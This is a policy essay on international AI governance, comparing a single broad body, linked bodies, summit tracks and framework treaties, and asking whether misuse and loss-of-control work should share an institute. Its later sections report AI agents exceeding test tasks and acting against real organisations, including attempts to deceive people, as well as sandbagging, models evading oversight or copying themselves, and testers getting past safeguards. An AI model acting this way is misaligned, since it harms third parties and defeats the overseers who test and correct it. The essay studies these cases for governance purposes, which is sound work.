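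Mottley's argument is more practical. She says that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). Figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, support her. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, and low-income countries have six. Many governments also cannot test models developed elsewhere, and the developers' own tests may not be enough. The UN's scientific panel reports that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

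If Mottley is right, capacity is part of the work on safety, and Haas would call the link between them substantive. A government that offers computing power only to win votes for a safety agreement is making a tactical link. The difference matters when budgets shrink, because donors can withdraw the computing power once they have the agreement, whereas cutting the budget for testers would weaken the agreement itself.

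But Mottley's argument covers only some of what developing countries want. It supports money for testing laboratories and incident teams, which a narrow body could also provide. It gives much less support to the regional pools of computer chips that participants in Bridgetown proposed, unless governments use the chips for testing. Mottley herself wants more than protection. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports her saying that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. That is a goal of economic development and national independence, and it needs a separate argument.

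States without AI laboratories could offer access to their markets in return. Mottley would make it a condition of sale that buyers have a "kill switch", which lets a government cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly argued, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a French initiative, before they could enter a market.

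Market power may be the strongest reason to want many members. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a laboratory that disliked its conditions could stop selling there. Leaving the markets of a hundred countries that had agreed on the same conditions would be harder. According to the United Nations, Guterres told the Global Dialogue that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility. Market power has limits, though, because a company can meet the conditions for the models it sells and still run a more dangerous one inside its own laboratory, where only the host country's government has authority.

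### When one dispute holds the rest hostage

Critics of linkage fear that a state will block everything to win on a single issue. The example with A and B shows when such a threat is credible. B gains 2 from a deal on X and Y, and would gain 3 if the deal also included Z, so it may refuse to sign unless A accepts Z. But A would rather have no deal than one that includes Z. If A holds firm, B loses the gain of 2, so A has good reason to doubt the threat.

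A third state, C, could be more dangerous if it gains nothing from X or Y but would gain 1 from Z. If the body works by consensus, C can block the whole package without losing anything. Members with little interest in the original agreement are the most likely to block it until they get something else, and a body that recruits many states with no AI industry may well recruit some of these. If C received a share of the computing power under Y, it would have something to lose by blocking the package. A body with a wide membership and a consensus rule therefore needs an agenda that offers each member something of value.

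The danger is much smaller if the others can go ahead without C, or if a majority is enough. Then C can hold up the agreement only if it is indispensable, as Japan and the EU were in the trade talks. A consensus rule gives the same power to states that are not indispensable. Conferences to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, have ended without agreement over disputes that involved only some members.

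A body could avoid hostage-taking through weak linkage, but this also weakens the bargain. If A gets its incident reports this year and promises computing power for next year, B has to trust A to deliver it. The all-or-nothing rule gives B some assurance, but it also gives C the chance to hold the deal hostage. Negotiators can limit the problem by linking only the issues that depend on each other, here X and Y, and dealing with Z elsewhere. Governments that care most about Z will object because they lose the leverage that a single package would have given them.

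Rothstein faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when developing countries were asking for changes across the world economy. According to Haas, he accepted that separate agreements had to fit together, so that countries that saw only costs in one could gain from another. But he saw a danger in putting everything into one global regime, because the coalition's largest demands could then affect every item on the agenda. He preferred separate regimes with a shared commitment to meet the developing countries' aspirations.

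## The case for several linked bodies

Rothstein prefers separate regimes with a shared commitment, and some researchers propose a similar arrangement for AI instead of a single body, whether narrow or broad. Each problem would have its own forum, with the members and decision rule that suit it, and the forums would be linked so that they could exchange information and support each other's agreements. A dispute over military AI would then hold up only the talks on military AI, and developing countries could negotiate over access without adding to the safety experts' agenda.

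### Regime complexes in climate policy

Much of the theory comes from the study of climate change. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) describe climate governance as a regime complex and argue that efforts to build a single comprehensive regime are unlikely to succeed. In an earlier draft, Keohane and Victor (2010) expect one only where almost all the most powerful states want similar things across a whole subject.

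The Belfer Center's summary, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, gives three reasons why climate policy turned out differently. The tasks vary too much for one institution to handle easily. Many governments doubt that a comprehensive agreement would be worth the concessions it requires. Governments that took up the issue at different times have also invested in different institutions, which they are reluctant to change. The last reason is weaker for AI, because most of its forums are only a few years old.

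The G20's Pittsburgh summit of September 2009 shows how another forum can help. Leaders made little headway on greenhouse gases in general, but they agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. Energy was one of 17 issues on the agenda, so the involvement of finance officials probably mattered more than a short agenda would have.

The Asia-Pacific Partnership was less successful. The United States created this six-country club for low-carbon technology after abandoning the Kyoto Protocol. According to Keohane and Victor, it never fulfilled its potential, partly because some members of the Bush administration opposed any effort to reduce global warming.

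Keohane and Victor think a regime complex can adapt more easily than any comprehensive regime that governments would accept, but only if it meets certain criteria. The Belfer Center summary lists six: compatible parts, accountable participants, and rules that are effective, clear, durable and consistent with scientific knowledge. It rates the climate arrangements of 2010 low on all six. A later paper from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, adds that small climate clubs must provide more information about their results so that diplomats can combine the clubs into stronger agreements. Without this information, decentralisation could become "chaos and inaction that masquerades as real policy".

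*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that AI governance was already a regime complex. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts this for commercial AI but not for strategic and military AI, where it sees only "opposed security architectures" with incompatible aims. This probably goes too far. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But a forum on military AI may well have little information it can share with the other bodies.

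### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared centralised and decentralised governance using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

Critics of a central body expect it to be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered harder subjects, including farm trade, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. States also need to set up a central body only once, but they have to negotiate each new forum separately.

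Separate bodies also allow forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the forum most likely to give it the result it wants. When the UN's trade and development conference tried to address intellectual property, richer states pushed the issue to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But forum shopping can break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines won a ban in a separate treaty after the existing weapons convention moved too slowly for them.

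Duplication is a more predictable problem. Each body needs a secretariat and experts in machine learning, who are in high demand. The bodies may also work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, governments encouraged the use of HFCs, which are greenhouse gases. This undermined their climate policy until they agreed to phase down HFCs in the Kigali Amendment.

A central body could assign a neglected problem to one of its departments. Separate bodies sometimes fill gaps without central direction, but this can be slow: a patchwork of trade agreements took decades to merge into the WTO. However, the failure of a central body could discourage governments from trying again, while a group of linked bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once.

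Cihon and colleagues leave open whether AI governance should be centralised. They think a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps.

Later research raises doubts about how well the bodies divide their work. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Geith and colleagues that found only a weak division by function among more than 100 AI institutions. Guey and colleagues also scored 15 AI bodies and agreements. All four that are open to any state got the top score for attention to development, but none of the eight that lean towards rights and safety, most of them Western-led, did. One of the four is WAICO, which China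 proposed in 2025 and which in June 2026 still had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

The scores rest on the researchers' reading of official documents, and the division is incomplete, since China signed the Bletchley declaration. But if safety and development end up in rival blocs, linking the forums will be more important and more difficult. Some researchers consider a regime complex the only realistic option anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Klein and Patrick, who envision different states joining different initiatives and expect non-binding agreements at first.

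### A summit with two tracks

Velasco and colleagues weigh three options for what the AI summits should cover. A summit only on the safety of advanced AI, building on Bletchley, could make concentrated progress but might seem to ignore the technology's benefits. Adding the opportunities of advanced AI, as at Seoul, could attract more participants. Adding other topics, as the French government did for Paris with tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture, would include still more people. But Velasco and colleagues question whether all these topics need coordination at that level.

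Velasco and colleagues do not formally rank the options. They put advanced AI first because they see a gap among existing forums. Their design comes closest to the option of adding opportunities, though it keeps these on a separate track. They published the memo on 3 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, so they could judge the French approach only by its plans.

In this design, Track 1 covers the governance of advanced AI. Its members are the core group of 15 states and the European Union, with the leading companies as members or observers. The core group chooses each host two years ahead, and its steering committee sets the Track 1 agenda for several years. Track 2 covers AI in the public interest. The host sets its agenda, and more countries attend. The full summit meets once a year, the core group holds an interim meeting, and any political declaration focuses on Track 1.

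This protects the safety talks, but it also removes much of the bargaining that a wider agenda allows. In the earlier example, state A wanted incident reports and state B wanted computing power. B has no AI companies, so it would probably have to raise computing power on Track 2 while A discussed incident reports on Track 1, where B would have no seat.

The list of possible core members can also be criticised for including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no state in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part at Bletchley. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that governance plans built on a club of technologically advanced states risk deepening global inequality, a criticism that people also make of the nuclear regime.

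### A framework agreement with protocols

A framework agreement is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves most specific duties to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was adopted under a 1985 framework convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a proposal for a "Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges".

States would first agree on definitions, a secretariat, a regular conference and a procedure for adopting protocols. Most could join at this stage because they would take on few duties. Smaller groups would then negotiate protocols on, say, incident reports, model testing and military AI, each binding only the states that joined it. Cihon and colleagues mention a similar idea, which is to split military AI into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use. A state that rejected the limits could still accept the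 testing standards.

However, states can join the framework and avoid the protocols that matter. Nearly every state has joined the UN's climate convention, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which also placed no obligations on developing countries. Keohane and Victor call Kyoto's practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic". Any state can also still veto a protocol if adopting it requires consensus, as it does under the weapons convention.

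Partial membership creates gaps as well. Suppose two countries can handle an incident properly only if both belong to a protocol on incident reports and another on cyber security. If each country has a 90% chance of joining each protocol, and these decisions are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four memberships are in place (0.9⁴). A single treaty on both subjects would raise this to 81%, provided the longer text did not make either country less likely to join.

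### Institutions divided by function

Ho and colleagues divide the work by function instead of by issue. They group eight functions into four possible institutions, each with precedents among existing bodies.

| Institution | Task | Existing model | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
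| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards, help with applying them, perhaps checks on compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization | AI changes faster than standards; states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to advanced AI for countries that lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It could spread dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; loss of safety researchers at those companies |

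These institutions could build on each other's work. The Commission might identify a danger, the Safety Project might develop a test for it, and the Governance Organization might turn the test into a standard. The Collaborative could then offer its technology only to states that apply the standard. Ho and colleagues also suggest that states could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they bar flights from countries that the aviation organisation has not certified. Such links would restore some of the bargaining that the two-track summit loses, because B could get its computing power in exchange for accepting safety rules.

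Another advantage is that the Governance Organization would deal with both misuse and accidents, so it could apply its standards before anyone knew which had occurred. But today's forums differ greatly from this design. The UN's scientific panel resembles the Commission, and the network of AI safety institutes does a little of the Safety Project's work, but none of the main forums checks whether companies comply with common standards. Ho and colleagues do not claim their grouping is the best, and they think some of the institutions could merge.

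### A break-in at a defence contractor

A difficult case helps compare the three designs. Suppose a civilian laboratory in country P is testing an AI agent that finds security flaws. The agent strays from its assigned targets and copies files on missile guidance from a defence contractor in country Q. The contractor can see only that someone in P has broken in, and alerts Q's defence ministry, which suspects espionage. Two days later, the laboratory notices what its agent has done.

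| Design | Who learns of it from P | Who investigates | How the case could fall between bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track summit | Nobody abroad, unless a summit pledge requires it | P's own authorities, since the summit has only a small secretariat | Q may have no seat on Track 1, and Track 2 deals with public benefits |
| Framework with protocols | Q's government, if both countries have joined a protocol on incident reports | Whoever the protocol names | A military exclusion may apply because the victim is a defence contractor |
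| Division by function | Nobody automatically, because none of the eight functions covers incident reports | The Governance Organization could check compliance with standards, and the Safety Project could study the agent | Nobody has the task of warning Q or combining the findings |

Careful drafting could close the gap that a military exclusion creates. If a protocol excludes only military uses of AI, it still covers this case, because a civilian laboratory was using the agent. If it excludes the whole "military domain", as the UN does for its scientific panel, lawyers could argue either way. States could avoid that argument by basing the protocol's scope on who operates the AI system, regardless of who the victim is.

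No design would make the investigation easy. Q would probably refuse to let foreigners examine the contractor's computers, whether they came from one of several linked bodies or from a single broad one. Investigators would have to rely mainly on the laboratory's records.

A broad body would have a clearer advantage in notification, because everyone would know whom to call. Linked bodies could match this by setting up one contact point for all AI incidents. Its staff would alert the governments concerned at once and decide later which body should take the case. Q might not believe P's explanation, but an early warning would at least give it a reason to check before it retaliated.

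### Staff, money and small states

Contact points and joint meetings need staff, and the number of possible links grows quickly as bodies are added, from 6 pairs among four bodies to 36 among nine. A common secretariat for nine bodies would need only nine links, one to each, but states would have to agree on who pays for it and where it is based. Velasco and colleagues warn that the host of a permanent secretariat may gain influence over it, and that states outside the host organisation, such as China in the case of the OECD, may not trust it.

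*Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change* describes a lighter method, orchestration, in which a leading organisation uses incentives to recruit, support and steer others. The UN could try this with AI bodies, though it would still need money for the incentives.

Small states have a further objection to having several bodies, because powerful states can more easily send representatives to every forum. According to Cihon and colleagues, the hundreds of environmental agreements have led to "treaty congestion", with extra costs for travel, monitoring and reporting. Velasco and colleagues also accept that frequent meetings can keep poorer countries away.

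A state might have only one official for AI. If it joins six bodies that each meet twice a year, and each meeting takes two weeks including preparation, the official will spend 24 weeks a year on them. One person could find the time, but would also have to understand model testing, the law of war and development finance. A single broad body covering the same issues would save the official some travel, but would require the same range of knowledge.

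Some of these costs are easy to reduce. Bodies could meet in the same city in the same week, and neighbouring states could share a delegate where their interests are similar. A small state could also stay out of some bodies, such as one on weapons it does not own. But if the bodies began to trade concessions with each other, that state would have no say in part of the bargain.

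## Is preventing misuse the same work as preventing loss of control?

Dividing issues among several bodies assumes that the issues can be separated. Misuse and loss of control are hard to separate because AI safety institutes already study both, often with the same tests. Adding misuse to the work of a body on loss of control would barely widen its scope if the two problems need the same work, but could take money and staff from the original task if they don't.

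### What an institute learns from its tests

When an AI safety institute tests a model, it measures the model's dangerous abilities, attacks the safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help, and looks for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Only some of the results help prevent both misuse and loss of control.

| Test | What it shows about misuse | What it shows about loss of control |
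|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | How much help a criminal could get | How much damage an AI agent could do on its own |
| Biology and chemistry | How much help a would-be poisoner could get | Little |
| Safeguards | How long an outside attacker needs to get past them | Little |
| Unprompted behaviour | Little | Whether the model exceeds its instructions |
| Sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) | Whether other scores are too low | Whether the model hides what it can do |

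Tests of hacking ability are the most useful for preventing both misuse and loss of control. The UK's AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated ones by May 2025, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. Its experts also probed models by hand, because automated tests often fail to show the full extent of a model's abilities. The cyber team planned to help colleagues test whether an AI system could break into its developer's network and steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The answer matters whether a foreign spy directs the theft or the system is trying to escape its developer's control.

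Tests in biology and chemistry mostly concern misuse. The US institute and Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models on it, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These results can show a developer that its model is too willing to help people who intend harm, but not whether the model would cause harm without being asked.

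Safeguards against misuse have improved, though none is secure. The UK AI Security Institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. With earlier generations of models, they needed only minutes to find a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, Computer Weekly reports. But developers do not build such safeguards to resist a model that deliberately subverts them, the institute warns in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The institute has separate teams for that problem.

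The misuse team also needs its colleagues who work on loss of control, because methods for detecting sandbagging come from their field. If a model sandbags on a hacking test, by deliberately doing badly, the institute will underestimate how useful the model would be to a criminal.

### Where the work diverges

Research on misuse starts from a human adversary. The UK institute studies how much skill a criminal would need, and its agenda includes experiments comparing less skilled people who have an AI model with others who have only the internet. Research on loss of control may involve no criminal, so the institute borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as working backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. The remedies also differ. A developer can keep criminals away from a model by checking who its users are, but those checks don't restrain a model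 that the developer's own staff are running inside the company.

The two problems also call for different amounts of testing. A criminal can keep trying until something works, so testers need to find only one way past a safeguard to show that it can fail. For unprompted behaviour, they need to know how often it happens. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average, and each run is independent. A test of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of catching the misbehaviour, and testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Even a large test may not show what the model would do in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test.

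Misuse research also needs more secrecy than research on loss of control, since a recipe for a toxin is dangerous in itself. The UK's AI Security Institute lists science with dangerous uses in its published agenda but gives no details of that work. Until December 2025 it shared its test results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it released ControlArena, a library of experiments on keeping AI agents under control, for anyone to use. Research on loss of control needs some secrecy too, because any test becomes less useful once developers have trained their models on it. But if a joint institute applied its rules for toxins to everything, outside researchers could no longer check or build on its work on loss of control.

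Finally, preventing misuse involves police and intelligence agencies, while much of the research on loss of control depends on universities and non-profits. Security agencies know a lot about threats, but their involvement can turn access to a model into a matter of national security. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show new models to the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that traced the request to the US national cyber director's office, but neither company had confirmed it. Such a delay would hold up tests for loss of control as much as tests for hacking. The UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so its access was not completely blocked.

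### A new name for the British institute

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI summit. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on offences such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

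Kyle said at the time that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore those risks.

Hogarth's claim has some support. By May 2024 the institute had tested leading models for their cyber, chemical and biological abilities as well as their abilities as agents. The renaming therefore shows only what happened when an institute that already covered both misuse and loss of control put more emphasis on misuse, not what happens when a body devoted to loss of control takes on misuse for the first time.

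Work on loss of control seems to have grown after the change. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists about 25 posts from the year before it and about 70 from the 20 months after. Judging by their titles and summaries, only one or two of the earlier posts deal mainly with loss of control, compared with at least 15 of the later ones, which cover sandbagging, sabotage, self-replication and monitoring AI agents. Post counts are an imperfect measure, since a short announcement counts as much as a year of research.

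The institute also funded more outside research. Its first grant fund under the new name, worth £5 million, covered human oversight of AI as well as misuse, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. A year later its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, had £27 million for some 60 projects. Some of the money came from foreign partners and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported.

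More money may explain the growth better than the new name. The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and roughly 100 employees of all kinds two years later. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. AI systems also improved. By the institute's measurements, the best models succeeded at hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time two years later. Any institute would probably have paid more attention to agents after that improvement.

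The institute's new remit is still broad in practice, although its director at the time described it as clearer and more focused in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The 2025 agenda covered six kinds of risk, including manipulation and a new programme on society's resilience to AI, and in February 2026 the institute published a pilot study of AI and workers' productivity. The institute dropped bias but kept several other subjects without an obvious security purpose.

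The government created a separate organisation when it wanted to do more against biological threats. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine work, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. This work needs doctors and biologists far more than it needs people who can test models. The AI Security Institute has continued its own research on biological AI tools.

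The main criticism is of the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, read it as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. Kyle described it more narrowly, as a way to assess scientific abilities that could have dangerous uses. Sharing experts with a defence laboratory does not bring the armed forces' own use of AI within the institute's scope, but it may make the institute less willing to criticise that use.

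### The American centre and the international network

In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, the US standards agency, and became the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Loss of control was not among these examples, and a focus on demonstrable risks could easily leave it out because much of the concern about it involved future systems.

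Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and international competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Lutnick's own explanation was closer to Carvao's, as he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (quoted in CIO Dive).

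The centre's later record is hard to assess because so little of it is public. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it stopped publishing its regular assessments and has no permanent leader, but HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this needs confirmation from a better source.

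Britain and the United States both shifted their AI institutes towards security, but the two institutes seem to have fared very differently. The US centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the UK institute's budget, and if HeadTopics is right, it also lost two directors within months. These problems would have hurt its work whatever its scope, so its decline, if there was one, is poor evidence that attention to misuse crowds out work on loss of control.

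The international network of institutes changed differently. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), the members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and concentrated on methods of testing and measurement, with the UK institute as coordinator. This narrowed the network's function more than its scope. Guidance on running fair tests helps address both misuse and loss of control, so members can cooperate on it even if they disagree about which danger matters more. That disagreement will matter again when they decide which tests to run first.

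### When agents attacked real targets

In 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations during tests, and several of the cases fit neither misuse nor loss of control well. Anthropic traced four incidents to cyber security tests from a single outside partner. The testers had told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million other records that showed signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious.

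The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case at the institute itself in July 2026. To learn how much AI models could help an attacker, the institute had given agents a difficult hacking task, with internet access and without the developers' usual cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including attempts to deceive people. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

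Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 made by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference may not hold elsewhere, because the numbers are small and some runs had errors in the task instructions. The institute also could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

The case began as a test for misuse, but nobody at the institute meant any harm. It could also reasonably be called an accident, because the staff had allowed open internet access and were not watching the agents. But in some runs the agents exceeded their task even though they had the instructions they needed to complete it properly. Whether this was loss of control depends on what counts as being able to stop an agent readily. The staff ended the tests within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the behaviour had begun up to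 three days earlier.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses a separate term, "genie behavior", presumably because a genie can grant a wish in a way its owner didn't want. The term fits these cases well, but it would not help an official who had to assign them to a governance body, because a criminal's agent could also behave like a genie. If it attacked a hospital the criminal had not chosen, the case would involve both misuse and loss of control.

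The International AI Safety Report 2026, published before these incidents, sorts risks into malicious use (such as cyber attacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs). These categories work well for a scientific review, but they would be a poor way to divide work between two bodies because the cause of an incident may be unclear at first, as in Mottley's example of the hacked bank. The UK institute's agenda avoids part of this problem because its work on autonomous systems covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that cause harm without meaningful human oversight, so one team could take such a case immediately.

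The cause still matters later, because police need to look for a criminal if someone misused the model, and the developer needs to correct the model if no one did.

### Signs that a joint remit helps or harms

Work on misuse has led to better tests for loss of control at least once, which is the best kind of evidence that covering both helps. Two months after its own incident, the UK institute published a new test that simulated similar conditions, and found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. An institute that studied only loss of control might have designed such a test anyway, but it would have needed hacking experts.

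Spending would be another sign, provided observers look at amounts as well as shares. Suppose an institute spends half of its £40 million budget on loss of control. It then takes on more misuse work, its budget grows to £66 million, and it spends a third of that on loss of control. The share has fallen, but the amount has risen from £20 million to £22 million. That would count as dilution only if the institute could have had the larger budget without the extra work, which is unlikely if ministers increased the budget because they were worried about crime.

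Harm from a joint remit would be easier to recognise in particular decisions. An institute might withhold a finding about loss of control under secrecy rules meant for weapons, or lose early access to a model because another government treats the model's hacking ability as a state secret. It might also move researchers from long-term work to the latest emergency. The UK institute may now face pressure to do this. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If the institute's work on loss of control slows over the following year despite the additional £120 million, while its cyber work grows, that would be the clearest evidence so far that the joint remit does harm.

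## Did wider agendas weaken the AI summits?

The AI summits offer a rough test of whether a wider agenda dilutes safety commitments. The first summit, in November 2023, had a narrow agenda and each of the next three hosts widened it, so we can compare what governments and companies promised on safety as the agenda grew. The test is rough because, between the first summit and the fourth, voters in Britain and the United States also replaced their governments, the number of signatories tripled, and AI became a much bigger business.

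### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants in the first summit, restricts the meeting to two dangers of advanced AI: loss of control, and misuse such as planning a biological or cyber attack with an AI system. Ministers accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people or replace workers on a large scale, but they thought that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other existing forums could deal with those problems better. They limited the event to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. The document does not mention military AI, and the misuse that ministers wanted to combat was by non-state actors.

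*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is broader than that agenda, mentioning privacy, bias, food security, biodiversity and the gap between rich and poor countries. But the governments' own plans for advanced AI list only two kinds of work: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies to deal with them. A declaration can therefore name a dozen issues without diverting much effort to any of them. The governments are also frank about danger, using some form of the word "risk" more than 15 times and warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

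Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration, including the United States, China and the UK. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

A British minister later told the UK Parliament that the summit's results included the AI Safety Institute, the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and companies' safety policies. The report is better evidence of the summit's effect than the institute is, because Britain could have founded the institute without a summit. The report needed other governments' support, and it has continued under four different hosts' agendas.

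Many critics thought the summit too narrow. More than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter, Computer Weekly reported, because large technology companies dominated it and workers had no place there. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who dismissed "frontier model" as a moving target that kept existing models out of regulation. By contrast, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the British government with defining the summit's scope precisely and describes the event as a substantive contribution to global governance. These judgements can both be right, because a meeting can make progress on loss of control and still be unfair to the people it leaves out.

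### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added two themes. In the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, leaders called for cooperation on "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Seoul still produced the most specific safety promises of the four summits, which suggests that adding topics does not always take something away from safety.

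Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed to explain how they assess the risks of their technology and which risks they consider "intolerable". They also agreed not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below that level, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024).

Governments became more specific too. Ministers from more than two dozen countries warned that AI could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, as The Daily Tribune's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* reported. They also described systems that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, whereas the Bletchley text had referred only to "issues of control".

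The leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, some of which had been created since Bletchley, as SecurityWeek noted. The resulting network has produced joint guidance on testing.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) lists leaders from the United States and the UK but not China, which was a step back from Bletchley. The added themes are an unlikely reason for China's absence from the list, since its proposals for AI governance put development first. The list may only reflect whom the hosts invited to the leaders' session.

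The companies' promises are harder to judge because each company sets its own limits. Suppose one company refuses to release a model that could help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, while another refuses only if the model could guide a beginner through the whole process. Both could keep their promises and still release very different systems. It is easier to check whether a company has published its limits. In the week before the Paris summit, Meta published a framework setting out its limits, and Google DeepMind revised its existing one. Comparing the limits in such frameworks was an obvious task for the next summit.

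### Paris, February 2025

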